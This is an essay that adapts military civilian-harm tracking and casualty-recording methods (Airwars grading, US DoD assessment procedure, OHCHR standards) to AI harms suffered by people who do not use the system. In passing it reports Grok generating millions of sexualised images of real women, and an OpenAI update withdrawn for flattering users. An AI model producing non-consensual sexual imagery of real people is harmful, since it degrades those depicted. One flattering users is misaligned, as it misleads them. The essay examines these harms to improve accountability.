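# Civilian harm tracking as a model for AI feedback from affected non-users

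## Why people who do not use a system are missing from its feedback

Civilian harm tracking is a military's own collection and analysis of data on the harm its operations do to civilians. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up an office for it in 2008, and several other militaries have since adopted some version of the practice. Independent groups also document war deaths and injuries. This work exists because the information a military routinely gathers while fighting leaves out much of what happens to civilians. Developers of AI systems have a similar gap, because the feedback that shapes their products comes mainly from users and customers, and many of the people AI systems harm are neither.

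On 22 August 2008, coalition aircraft attacked the Afghan village of Azizabad, where troops were looking for a militant commander. Officials announced that the operation had killed 30 militants and no civilians. Within hours they raised the civilian figure to five. The United Nations mission in the country found evidence that about 90 civilians had been killed, 60 of them children. After mobile phone footage of the bodies came out, the coalition investigated again and concluded that 33 civilians had died.

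In January 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, for sexualised images of Jess Asato, a British MP who had condemned such images a few days earlier. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her court filing describes a video that turned one of her television interviews into a scene of men assaulting her, with details that no user had requested. She sued in June and later asked the court to order permanent technical measures to stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data.

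Asato and the villagers had no say in the operation that affected them, and the operator's routine measures of its own performance would not have counted them. Asato does post on X, so "non-user" describes a person's role in a particular incident. It means someone affected by an AI system who neither operated it nor chose to use it.

### What operators measure

After a strike, a military carries out a battle damage assessment to check whether the munition worked, whether it hit the intended target and what it did to enemy fighters. *Tracking Civilian Harm from the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, 2025) explains why commanders learn little about civilians from these assessments. Analysts often rely on aerial surveillance, which cannot show people under rubble, and evidence of who died tends to emerge over the following hours, days and weeks, after the assessment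 is finished.

People outside the military are often better placed to notice civilian harm. Karlshoej-Pedersen reports that in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, referrals from third parties accounted for more than 70 percent of investigations into such harm. This suggests that the coalition would have opened fewer than a third as many investigations if it had relied on its own reporting. The figure covers only harm that was investigated, so it doesn't show how much everyone missed.

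An AI developer has users' ratings, logs of prompts and replies, and complaints from customers. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, may hold some of this too. All of it comes from people who used the product or paid for it.

Some user feedback becomes training data. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The developer fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Paid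 raters make many of the comparisons, but developers can also use ratings from users, as OpenAI did for a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025 because the update flattered people.

That formula has no term for a third person. If a reply humiliates a stranger, her humiliation lowers the score only to the extent that the rater minds it. Developers know this, and they give raters written instructions to mark down certain outputs. Many also use other AI models to judge replies against written principles. A non-user's interests can therefore affect the score, but only through someone else's guess about them, which she has no ordinary way to correct.

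The Grok images show how large a harm can grow while looking like healthy use. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, at least 41 percent of those it reviewed, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included men and children and estimated just over three million sexualised images. The Independent reports that the group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature had produced over 11 days. In a usage log, nearly all of these images would appear as fulfilled requests, and the people who made the requests had little reason to rate the results badly.

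A public outcry led xAI to limit the feature to paying users on 9 January and to add technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. JURIST notes that Grok was still producing such images after that. Pressure has since come from regulators and courts. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two US attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November. A non-user can reach a developer through a lawsuit, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and very few of the people in the three million images can bring one.

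Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, doubt that a company's own audits are enough to find these harms. They argue that internal audits attend at most to what regulators and customers care about, mainly to reduce liability, and can neglect the concerns of "affected non-users". A company that makes policing software will put its police customers first, even where the community affected by the software wants something different. Internal auditors also sometimes drift towards problems that are easier to measure. Raji and colleagues support this with cases and do not measure how often it happens. They also point out that outsiders, including journalists, academics and regulators, uncovered some of the most striking known examples of algorithmic harm, which fits the coalition's experience with third-party referrals.

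### Harm, tracking and recording

The US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), the instruction that governs American practice, defines a civilian casualty as a death or physical injury. Civilian harm includes casualties as well as damage that military operations cause to civilian objects, such as homes. As a matter of policy, American forces also consider, as far as practicable, other effects on the services and infrastructure that civilian life depends on, though "mere inconveniences" do not count.

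Concluding that civilian harm occurred does not in itself mean that anyone broke the law of war. A military can therefore acknowledge a death and learn from it without first deciding who was guilty, and an AI developer could likewise separate harm from liability.

People in the field long used "casualty recording", "casualty tracking" and "casualty counting" interchangeably. Every Casualty Counts' *Casualty recording, casualty tracking* describes the confusion this caused, and the consultation that the organisation began in 2023 to agree on terms with the UN human rights office and three other bodies. The distinction that matters most is between tracking and recording:

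- Civilian harm tracking is internal. An armed actor gathers data on the deaths, injuries, property damage and other harm that its own operations cause.
- Casualty recording is the systematic and continuous documentation of every individual whom armed violence kills or injures, whichever side was responsible. States and intergovernmental bodies can do it, but much of the work falls to independent monitoring groups.

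Both descriptions follow Every Casualty Counts' *"Casualty recording" and "civilian harm tracking"*, though usage varies a little. The Standards for Casualty Recording, launched in 2016, had a narrower definition that covered only people killed, according to a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog (2016).

A military knows what it fired, where and when, but may know almost nothing about who was in the building. A monitoring group can often find out who was there but seldom sees the military's strike records. Airwars' *Methodology* describes how the group narrows this gap by archiving official military reports to compare with the public record. Similarly, the developer or deployer of an AI system has the logs, but the person harmed has the evidence of what the output did to her.

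### From Kabul to the Pentagon

In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld maintained that reliable facts about civilian casualties were next to impossible to get. Units recorded some casualties in their reports, but they had little guidance on what to collect, and commanders often could not tell whether an outside allegation was true. After Azizabad made this inability embarrassing, General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO-led force, created the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which began as two people and a spreadsheet in the Kabul operations centre. Its first purpose was largely defensive, since officials wanted to be able to contest allegations they believed were false.

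By late 2009 the cell had enough data in its spreadsheet to also look for trends, according to Every Casualty Counts' *How civilian casualties were "tracked" in Afghanistan*. In 2011 the force expanded the cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, whose findings influenced tactical orders and training. The UN mission kept its own record throughout, so the two organisations could compare records.

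Other forces followed slowly. The UN Security Council added a tracking cell to the mandate of the African Union force in Somalia in 2012, but the cell did not start work until June 2015, according to *Civilian harm reporting mechanisms* (Bijl, 2022), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The Netherlands opened a channel for reports about its own military in late 2024. Independent monitoring grew over the same period, and groups such as Airwars now follow the common standards of 2016.

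US policy lagged behind practice. The Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, published an action plan in August 2022 and the instruction quoted above in December 2023. Under the instruction, regional and other major commands must have staff who receive reports of civilian harm from both troops and outsiders, and must normally publish results every quarter. The department must also maintain a way for the public to submit information online. Karlshoej-Pedersen warned in May 2025 that the Trump administration's priorities might prevent some of this from happening as planned.

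### Four kinds of non-user

Non-users of AI are a more varied group than civilians near a strike, so it helps to sort them by how they encounter the system.

- Some are people about whom an AI system helps somebody decide. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched an old licence photograph of him to footage of a shoplifter.
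- Some find themselves depicted or described in a system's output. Samantha Smith, whom X users undressed with Grok, told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised", and xAI answered the broadcaster's questions with an automatic message, according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to 'digitally remove women's clothing'* (2026).
- Some are physically nearby. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.
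- Some are targets, against whom another person turns the system. In early 2024 fraudsters used a video call with AI-generated likenesses of colleagues to make an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transfer about $25 million.

The categories overlap (Asato belongs to both the second and the fourth), but they help predict what a person will be able to report. Everyone at the scene of a car crash knows that a car was involved, and the company has the vehicle's data. Someone rejected by an employer or singled out by the police may never learn that software played a part. The victim of a faked call knows about the fraud but probably doesn't know which company's model produced the faces. A single complaint form that asks for the product's name and a copy of the conversation would suit few of these people.

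### The path of a report

A report from someone who is affected by a system but does not use it has to pass through six steps before it can change anything. The American military's procedure for civilian harm has a version of each step.

1. Receive the report. Somebody has to run a channel that the people affected know about and can use. Bijl found that African Union and US-led operations in Somalia and Yemen relied on online portals, in places where many civilians had little or no internet access.
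2. Verify it, which means establishing what happened, when, where and to whom.
3. Attribute the harm to a particular operation or, with AI, to a particular system and the organisation that deployed it. Civilians can seldom tell which member of a coalition bombed them, as Karlshoej-Pedersen observes.
4. Decide. A person with authority accepts or rejects the conclusion and settles what should follow from it.
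5. Change practice, so that the same thing is less likely to happen to somebody else.
6. Answer the person harmed, with an acknowledgement, an explanation or some form of amends.

The steps do not always come in this order. In the US procedure, staff first try to attribute the harm early on, by comparing the report with records of operations. If they find no American operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend ending the review. Incomplete military records can therefore end a review before anyone has looked closely at what happened. An AI developer that rejected every complaint it could not match to a logged conversation would run the same risk. Aggregated individual reporting, a proposal to pool many people's reports about one system and act on the patterns, would depend less on matching any single report.

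A force can also do one step well and neglect the rest. CIVIC (2023), an organisation that works on the protection of civilians in conflict, regards amends as only one part of a response that also needs recording, investigation and tracking. The opposite failure, collecting reports without replying to them, seems to be more common. Civilians who used the channels that Bijl studied rarely heard anything back, and many of her interviewees described the frustration and anger that followed, and sometimes hostility towards the force responsible.

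## How casualty monitoring groups record and verify reports

Monitoring groups usually look for reports where people already post them online, rather than waiting for civilians to file complaints. Someone who has lost a relative therefore does not need to know that a reporting channel exists, although somebody nearby still needs an internet connection. Most of the work comes afterwards, when researchers turn scattered and sometimes false claims into a record that outsiders can check.

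Airwars, a British organisation that began in 2014 by following the US-led air campaign in Iraq and Syria, publishes its procedure in detail. Its *Casualty Recording* reports an archive of 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths from 12 conflicts, with 192,885 preserved items of evidence, or about 15 per incident.

### From a post to an incident

Every day researchers read news and social media in the language of the place they are monitoring. They use residents' groups, Facebook pages that commemorate the dead, videos, other monitoring groups' reports and occasionally militant propaganda, which Airwars labels as such. They also need to know the local idiom. According to Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), people in Gaza rarely refer to the "Israeli state", so the Arabic-speaking researchers have to recognise the expressions that residents do use for Israeli forces.

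Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) describes how the group turns a claim into a published incident. Once researchers have a claim with a distinct date and location, they search its key words across social media and try to find every public source that refers to it. They save a copy of each source because posts and accounts can vanish. Since spring 2025 they have had an archiving tool that also lets them tag a source with details such as the number of deaths it reports. They link all the sources under one event code, and the incident then counts as "researched", though it has no agreed toll or named perpetrator yet. A wider team of casualty recording specialists reads the sources, writes an account of the strike, and adds the toll, the location where possible, and the party that sources hold responsible. After at least three rounds of review, the group publishes the incident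 as "assessed".

Which reports researchers merge as duplicates depends on how they define an incident. Airwars defines it as a single time and place at which, according to sources, a weapon killed or injured civilians. Ten posts about harm at the same house on the same evening therefore count as one incident. If nobody knows the exact time of several deaths, researchers may group them as one incident until they learn more. They can count the same victims twice if they wrongly split an incident, or lose one from the record if they wrongly merge two.

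The UN human rights office (OHCHR) warns of "circular reporting" in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019). If several newspapers carry a story from the same news agency, a recorder has only one source. Anyone collecting complaints about an AI-generated image would have the same problem if hundreds of accounts had reposted it.

Airwars then places the incident on a map. Its staff call a location "exact" only if they can match imagery of the strike to a spot on a satellite picture. A report that names a school isn't enough, because the bomb may have landed next door. Airwars lists that case under "nearby landmark", and vaguer ones under the street, neighbourhood, village, town or, at worst, province.

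Published entries can still contain errors. One entry in Airwars' *Iran* concerns an alleged US attack on a wedding in the port of Kuhestak on 1 September 2026, which killed five people. The English address puts Kuhestak in Isfahan, which is far inland, while the Persian address correctly gives the coastal province of Hormozgan. Readers can spot the mistake because Airwars keeps the original-language text.

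### Names and numbers

Airwars names the dead wherever it can, partly because militaries have often denied responsibility. Names also help researchers find duplicates. According to OHCHR, the UN's records of deaths in Syria included only people for whom it had a date and place of death, a first name, a family name and the father's name. The father's name distinguished people who shared a first name and family name.

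Airwars records the death toll as a range, using the latest figure from each source. If a local newspaper reports five deaths and later ten, while a hospital reports eight, the range is eight to ten. Airwars does not count people missing under rubble unless a source says they died.

Disagreement over whether a victim was a civilian can widen the range further. Airwars assumes that a victim was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise. If sources disagree about whether a dead man was a civilian or a fighter, Airwars adds him to the maximum count for both groups and to the minimum for neither. Other groups follow the majority of sources, give priority to certain kinds of source or decide by discussion, according to Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*.

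These decisions can change how people understand a whole war. The United States and Israel fought Iran for 40 days from 28 February 2026. By 21 March, the US-based group HRANA had counted 3,230 people killed in Iran, 1,406 of them civilians, according to Reuters' *How many people have been killed in the US-Israeli war on Iran?* The Kurdish-Iranian rights group Hengaw published its final count, *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), on the day of the ceasefire. Hengaw counted more than twice as many deaths as HRANA's earlier count, but fewer civilians. The two groups must have disagreed about who was a civilian or had information about different victims, and probably both.

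### Grades of confidence

Airwars gives each attack two separate ratings. One of them, "strike status", describes how well the sources establish who carried out the attack. A strike is "declared" if a party has explicitly accepted carrying it out, "likely" if at least two sources attribute it to a particular party, and a "single source claim" if only one does. It is "contested" if sources name different parties or nobody.

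The other rating is for the civilian harm. Airwars calls these grades provisional and gives the following criteria:

- **Confirmed.** A specific party to the conflict has accepted responsibility for killing or injuring civilians in this incident.
- **Fair.** Two or more credible sources report the harm, often with biographical details, photographs or video, and a party to the conflict was probably or certainly carrying out strikes nearby on that date. The group thinks that these cases most urgently need an official investigation.
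- **Weak.** Only one source reports the harm so far. It may still be a good one, with pictures and victims' details, and there was a strike nearby.
- **Contested.** Sources blame different parties, for instance both coalition and Russian aircraft, or attribute the deaths to ground forces as well.
- **Discounted.** Researchers or others can show that the dead were fighters or that somebody else was most likely responsible. Airwars also uses this grade if it decides that the incident probably harmed no civilians.

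"Confirmed" measures something different from the grades below it, although the list looks like a scale of certainty. An incident is graded "confirmed" only after an admission, so a "fair" incident can have much better evidence. An admission can also leave out important details. In CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force*, a monthly casualty report, the coalition against Islamic State accepts that a strike on Hawijah in Iraq in June 2015 killed civilians, but says it could not confirm how many. Anyone using the grades to judge evidence therefore needs to look at the sources too.

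### Grading the Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Applying the published criteria to this strike gives the following grade.

1. **Is there a distinct event?** The claims concern one building on one morning, so they form a single incident.
2. **How many sources report it?** There are many, including a local prosecutor, news organisations and human rights groups, and satellite imagery supports them. That takes the case above "weak", provided that the reports don't all go back to the prosecutor.
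3. **Who died?** Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* quotes an Associated Press account of the group's research, which took months. Researchers established the identities of 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff and five parents.
4. **What is the range?** Airwars puts the dead at 157 to 168 and the injured at 95 to 111. The lower figure for deaths is the same as the number of people identified.
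5. **Who was responsible?** Airwars describes it as a likely US strike. A UN fact-finding mission went further and concluded that an American Tomahawk missile had been aimed at the school, as YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports.
6. **Has anyone accepted responsibility?** Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not.

On these facts the strike status is "likely" and the harm grade is "fair". Only an American admission would raise the grade. More names or better footage would not, and the UN's conclusion did not. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes such an admission in another case, an August 2026 report to Congress that acknowledged deaths from two attacks in Yemen the year before.

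The grade could also fall. Missile fragments suggesting an Iranian misfire would make the case "contested", and proof that another party carried out the strike would make it "discounted" as an American strike. If all the reports turned out to come from one original source, the grade would be "weak", though that is hard to imagine with 157 identified victims.

A strike in Lamerd on the same day is hard to place between "fair" and "contested". EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026) reports that Airwars mapped three apparent hits by Precision Strike Missiles near a sports hall and homes, and that US Central Command denied striking the city. A denial alone shouldn't change the grade, because it doesn't identify another suspect and any military could issue one to lower a grade. A credible claim that somebody else fired the missiles would make the case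 contested.

### The Iran war

The war spread quickly to Iran's neighbours and to shipping. On 19 June, ten weeks after the ceasefire, the group released findings on 1,000 incidents it had tracked in 14 countries, according to Airwars' *Research*. The public archive grows more slowly because the group adds incidents only after full review. By December it had 210 incidents involving Iran, including some from American strikes after the ceasefire.

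To make its work useful sooner, Airwars opened a library of sources its researchers had collected on incidents they had not yet assessed. It limits access to people it knows and forbids them to share the links publicly. Investigators can therefore see a video months before Airwars settles on a casualty toll, without Airwars appearing to endorse an early number.

Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) sets out the separate rules needed for researching attacks on ships. Few people witness a strike on a tanker, and the pictures show no landmarks. But many ships broadcast their positions, accurate to within roughly 10 metres if nobody is jamming or faking the signal. Researchers monitored maritime security bulletins, trade publications and union reports. They also read local media in the crews' home countries, because a sailor's death in the Gulf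 may be reported mainly in his home town.

The rule for rubble did not work for missing sailors, because their bodies might never be found. When documenting events live, Airwars counted missing sailors as dead if no one had reported their rescue after 96 hours. It also counted rescued sailors as injured if they had needed any medical treatment, even if officials had called them "unharmed".

Airwars has changed what "fair" means as it has adapted its method. A "fair" incident generally needs at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed strike nearby. In Gaza, where people take for granted that the bombs are Israeli, one source that names a party is enough if the incident is otherwise credible. At sea in 2026, Airwars graded incidents "fair" even when no source named a party, and listed Iran, Israel and the United States as possible perpetrators. Each change makes sense where it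 applies, but together they make it misleading to compare the share of "fair" incidents across wars.

### When two air forces bomb the same country

Civilians in Iran found it especially hard to tell who had bombed them, because American and Israeli forces were attacking at the same time, sometimes in the same city.

Weapon fragments can show which country carried out a strike. Between the United States and Israel, only the United States has Tomahawks, so a Tomahawk fragment points to a US strike. But Israel also uses many American-made bombs, and a fragment of one could have come from either air force. Official statements help only if they are specific. A government that announces attacks on "targets in Tehran" has not accepted responsibility for any particular strike, and Airwars gives the status "declared" only when officials acknowledge the individual event.

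Some investigators attribute strikes to the United States and Israel jointly. Amnesty International's *USA/Israel/Iran* (2026) covers attacks on crowded parts of Tehran that killed and injured dozens of civilians in March. According to Common Dreams, Amnesty examined satellite images, verified 60 videos of three attacks and compared statements by American, Israeli and Iranian officials. It held the "US-Israeli coalition" responsible.

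If the evidence doesn't show which government carried out a strike, it is honest to say so, but each government can then leave the explaining to the other. Dutch aircraft carried out the 2015 strike on Hawijah, for example, and the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths without naming the country responsible. The Dutch public learned of its air force's role only in 2019, from journalists. A person harmed by an AI product that can draw on several companies' models could also be left not knowing which company was responsible. Airwars rates harm and responsibility separately, so it can record the harm even when it doesn't yet know who caused it.

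### Other ways to keep a record

Iraq Body Count, which a group of mostly British and American volunteers started in 2003, relies mainly on published reports. Its staff compare news stories about violent deaths of civilians in Iraq and add data from hospitals, morgues, charities and officials. The project originally required two independent reports before adding a death to its database. Working from published reports is cheap enough to continue for decades, and outsiders can look up the evidence.

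Counting casualties from news reports misses deaths that no journalist hears about. From the invasion to June 2006, Iraq Body Count recorded 47,668 civilian deaths. The Iraq Family Health Survey, a household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths for the same period. The survey's figure includes fighters, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. When WikiLeaks published American military logs in 2010, Iraq Body Count estimated that they contained about 15,000 civilian deaths it had not recorded, mostly from incidents that killed only a few people.

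National groups can interview people to find some of the deaths that nobody posted about. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, founded in 2011, has members inside the country who speak to relatives, witnesses and medical workers and collect names, dates and places. A neighbour may also know whether a victim was a fighter. However, coverage depends on where the members are and whether people there dare to talk to them. A group with roots in one political camp may hear much more about the other camp's crimes. Outsiders also have to take confidential testimony largely on trust.

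HRANA's parent organisation, Human Rights Activists in Iran, combines interviews and local contacts with open sources. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* counts 6,324 incidents comprising 12,798 separate attacks in the 40-day war, based on 177 verified sources. The organisation warns that this is not a complete account.

UN human rights staff set a higher bar. For each piece of information, OHCHR advises recorders to look for two further sources that are both reliable and independent. One may be enough if the original source is a reliable victim or eyewitness, and it can be the recorder's own observation, such as injuries that match the story. In exceptional cases, staff may accept a detailed account that fits what they know about the event and about similar ones. They then ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a given number of people died at that place on that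 date in connection with the conflict. (The US military uses its own standard, "more likely than not".)

Governments find UN figures difficult to dismiss, but the figures tend to be low. The UN mission in Libya warned that its numbers were probably incomplete. In Syria, the UN human rights office had so much trouble getting reliable information that it stopped producing casualty figures for a time. The UN's authority also doesn't guarantee that its conclusions will persuade everyone. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argued that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case for its finding of war crimes.

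When several groups record deaths in the same war, researchers can also use their lists to estimate how many deaths all of them missed. Suppose group A has *a* names, group B has *b* names, and *m* names are on both lists. B recorded *m*/*a* of the deaths that A recorded. If B recorded the same share of all *N* deaths, then *b*/*N* = *m*/*a*, which gives *N* = *ab*/*m*. With lists of 600 and 500 names and 300 in common, the estimate is 1,000 deaths. Together the lists contain 800 deaths, so an estimated 200 are on neither.

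UN statisticians used a more elaborate version of this method for Syria. In 2022 they estimated that 306,887 civilians had died over ten years, of whom various groups had individually documented 143,350. The method works badly if the lists depend on each other. Groups that read the same newspapers, or that can all reach the same towns, will share too many names, and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires records good enough to show that two entries refer to the same person.

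### Standards, consent and the safety of sources

Under the Standards for Casualty Recording, which Every Casualty Counts maintains, recorders should decide in advance whom they will count, publish their definitions and methods, apply them equally to all sides, and keep records open to correction. According to the group's *What data should casualty recorders collect?*, an entry should include the place, date, source, number killed, type of death, and actors and perpetrators involved, along with each victim's name, age and sex.

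OHCHR has a similar list but does not require names. In some wars the unidentified people are mostly women and children, so leaving them out would distort the figures as well as lower them. OHCHR staff must review every allegation within the scope they have set, and say publicly what standard of proof they used and where their data are weak. OHCHR also recommends running a new system for a trial period before publishing anything from it.

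Protecting the people who provide information is a recorder's first step and highest priority. Before contacting someone, a recorder should assess the risks to that person and choose a means of communication accordingly. The recorder must then explain who may see the information and what the risks are, and get the person's consent to the specific use. Recorders store the terms of consent with the information and keep contact details so that they can ask again if the intended use changes.

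Even when a source has consented to sharing information, OHCHR advises staff to reassess the danger each time they consider sharing it, and to withhold it if necessary. Some statistics, such as a breakdown of deaths by ethnicity or religion, may also inflame a conflict. Militaries that invite reports have to think about the same risks. Karlshoej-Pedersen points out that civilians may be in danger if others see them communicating with armed forces.

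Open-source groups are in a different position because much of their material is already public. Airwars does not ask every family before using a name or photograph from social media, but it invites relatives to request changes or removals. It believes that marking each death publicly has value, and some families have sent in photographs themselves. That policy would be a poor model for handling sexualised AI images, because publishing the victim's name and the picture could harm her again. A channel for such cases would need to keep the evidence without displaying it.

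### The objection to recording from a distance

Remote recorders can use only the information that gets out of a conflict zone. The UK Home Office's *IRN Country Bulletin Security situation* notes that the Iranian authorities imposed a near-total internet blackout during the war, which limited the information leaving the country. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* illustrates the broader problem with Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, which are known mostly through media coverage, organisations such as Airwars and databases of violent events. The mass killing of protesters in January 2026 and then another war followed, and each new crisis drew attention away from the last.

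The sources may also be partisan. Iran's government had reasons to publicise children killed by American missiles and to conceal the deaths of soldiers. Opposition groups abroad have their own loyalties. Requiring two sources gives little protection if the same ministry controls both.

Airwars acknowledged in *Cause for Concern* (2015) that Islamic State's control of territory made field investigations almost impossible and that most journalists there had fled or died. Claims were fragmentary, and some of those on social media came with "health warnings".

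Airwars includes sources regardless of their politics, even partisan ones, and archives them with the incident for readers to see. It uses ranges and grades to express uncertainty, and it can revise an entry. For example, Airwars (2023) recorded an alleged Turkish drone attack in Iraqi Kurdistan on the day it happened and last updated the record four weeks later. The group presents its archive as a starting point for other people's investigations rather than a verdict.

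Some evidence suggests that the method works. In Gaza, researchers compared the names they found with those published by the Hamas-run health ministry, whose figures Israeli and American officials had questioned. By July 2024 they had checked nearly 3,000 names from the first 17 days of the war, and about three-quarters were on the ministry's list. Inventing that many matching names would have been very difficult. The overlap supports the claim that these people died, but it is weaker evidence of who was a civilian and provides no information about victims missing from both lists.

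Grades can warn readers about doubtful claims, but they help much less with missing reports, because a death that nobody mentions never gets a grade. This would be a bigger problem with AI, where a rejected job applicant may have nothing to post. The remedy in war has been to add people on the ground. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (Connet, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) brought together Human Rights Activists in Iran, CIVIC and Airwars, and drew on first-hand accounts from Iranian civilians as well as what people had managed to put online.

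## How a military assesses a report of civilian harm

An alleged American strike on a wedding in Kuhestak killed five people and wounded 67. Within three days, the US military was reviewing it, according to *U.S. military reviewing deadly strike on Iranian wedding* (Ravid, 2026). Instruction 3000.17 of December 2023 governs such reviews. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, still cites the instruction on the web page where it takes reports from the public.

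Before the instruction gave the regional commands a common procedure, each had its own, and Congress ordered an outside study of them. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) carried out the study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and published it as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. They interviewed more than 80 officials, military staff and aid workers, and found that practice differed a lot between regions and that the military's records were sometimes incomplete. The instruction has since changed some of what they criticised, but their study still shows where a report is likely to get stuck.

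### What a report has to contain

Each major command has an assessment cell, which should include people who know about intelligence, weapons, relations with civilians and the region's language and culture. Troops must tell the cell as soon as practicable if they learn that an operation may have killed or injured civilians. The cell also considers information from allies, journalists, aid organisations, social media and the public, so a newspaper article can start an assessment even if no victim has complained.

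The US Department of Defense sets a low minimum for what the cell needs to know:

- the date, time and specific location of the incident
- whether deaths, injuries or damage may have occurred
- whether US military operations may have caused them.

A report does not need victims' names, photographs or proof of who dropped the bomb. If one of the basic details is missing, the cell should try to get it from whoever sent the report, where practicable.

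When there is information that an American operation may have killed or injured civilians, the command must promptly start an assessment unless it orders an investigation instead. It doesn't have to assess property damage. Commanders set their own criteria for that and may limit assessments to certain protected sites, so a command may never assess the destruction of a family's house while they were out.

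Few reports arrive through the public channels. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, Africa Command handled six reports in 2025, including two left over from the year before. Two came through its online portal, both from civil society organisations, and staff found the other four in open sources. None came from a relative using the portal alone. The command closed one report after an initial assessment and ordered investigations into two, while three remained open. It accepted that civilians had been harmed in one of the three cases it finished, but six cases are too few to give a meaningful acceptance rate.

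### Finding the strike

In the initial review, staff look for duplicate reports and for an American operation that could have caused the harm. If they find no such operation, the case may end there.

The outcome depends heavily on how far from the reported place and time assessors look. The instruction calls for "appropriately sized" windows but gives no figures. *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) reports that officials in Afghanistan typically rejected a claim if coalition forces had not operated in the area within 72 hours of it.

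In an invented example, a man reports that an explosion near his village killed his sister on 3 May. 3 May was actually the date of her burial. She died the evening before, at a farm 6 km from the point marking the village on the military's map. The command recorded three American strikes in the area that week.

| Strike | Date | Distance from the village |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 May | 6 km |
| B | 3 May | 14 km |
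| C | 5 May | 3 km |

Strike A killed her, but a reviewer who searches only 3 May, and only within 5 km, finds nothing and can recommend closing the case. Strike A falls outside both limits, so the reviewer has to add a day on either side and widen the radius to 10 km to find it. A search covering three days on either side and a radius of 15 km returns all three strikes, and somebody then has to work out which one killed her.

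A wider search window brings in more irrelevant strikes. If *d* is the number of strikes per square kilometre per day, a search of radius *r* over *T* days will pick up about *d* × π*r*² × *T* unrelated strikes by chance. Going from one day and 5 km to seven days and 15 km multiplies that number by 63. This hardly matters in a quiet campaign. Al Jazeera's *‘Killed us twice’* reports that Africa Command counted 37 of its own strikes in Somalia in 2018. If they had been spread evenly over the country, even the larger window would have caught an unrelated strike less than once in a thousand searches. Strikes do cluster, but a reviewer in Somalia can still search widely. In a city under constant bombardment, the same window could return dozens of candidates.

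If the search window is too narrow, the military closes the case before anyone has considered the evidence of harm, and the sender may not know that the date was the problem. The main risks of too wide a window are that it takes extra staff time and may leave doubt about which strike was responsible, so it makes sense to start wide and narrow the search later. Someone matching complaints to an AI system's logs would face a similar difficulty, because a victim usually knows when she saw an image but not when somebody generated it.

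A search of strike records cannot find a strike that nobody logged properly, even if the search window is well chosen. McNerney and colleagues learned that staff sometimes typed strike records by hand, and that some members of the cell for Iraq and Syria could not open the classified network that held the official post-strike assessments. After the military replaced the system that stored its strike videos, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. Another official told them, "I know from experience that data is missing," but he couldn't say how much.

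Errors in the report itself can be just as damaging. Airwars' English-language address for the Kuhestak strike was wrong, and anyone who relied on it would have searched hundreds of kilometres from the wedding.

### Who assesses and who approves

If the initial review finds a possible match, the cell or another unit carries out the full assessment. Nobody directly involved in the event may take part in either stage.

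Experience in Afghanistan shows why this rule is useful. Until spring 2019, boards of 10 to 15 people judged reports there, and most members came from the unit that had carried out the strike. One official told McNerney and colleagues that a person who had helped to identify the target "might be more likely to believe there weren't" civilian casualties. The boards were also slow, because such large groups could not meet often, and members left as units rotated. The force replaced the boards with an assessor from its civilian casualty team who had no part in the operation and had help from a legal adviser.

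The assessors must consider all reasonably available information from inside and outside the government. Their report lists the sources, summarises the evidence, and includes lessons for future operations. It may also recommend an investigation.

The commander or a delegate then reviews the report, so the assessors, though independent of the strike team, are not independent of the command. Approval means the staff conducted the assessment properly and its results fit the evidence they documented. The approving official also states whether they agree with each recommendation, so a commander can accept that a strike killed civilians and still reject a proposed change in tactics. A commander who does not approve the report can return it with guidance, ask another command to assess the case, or order an investigation.

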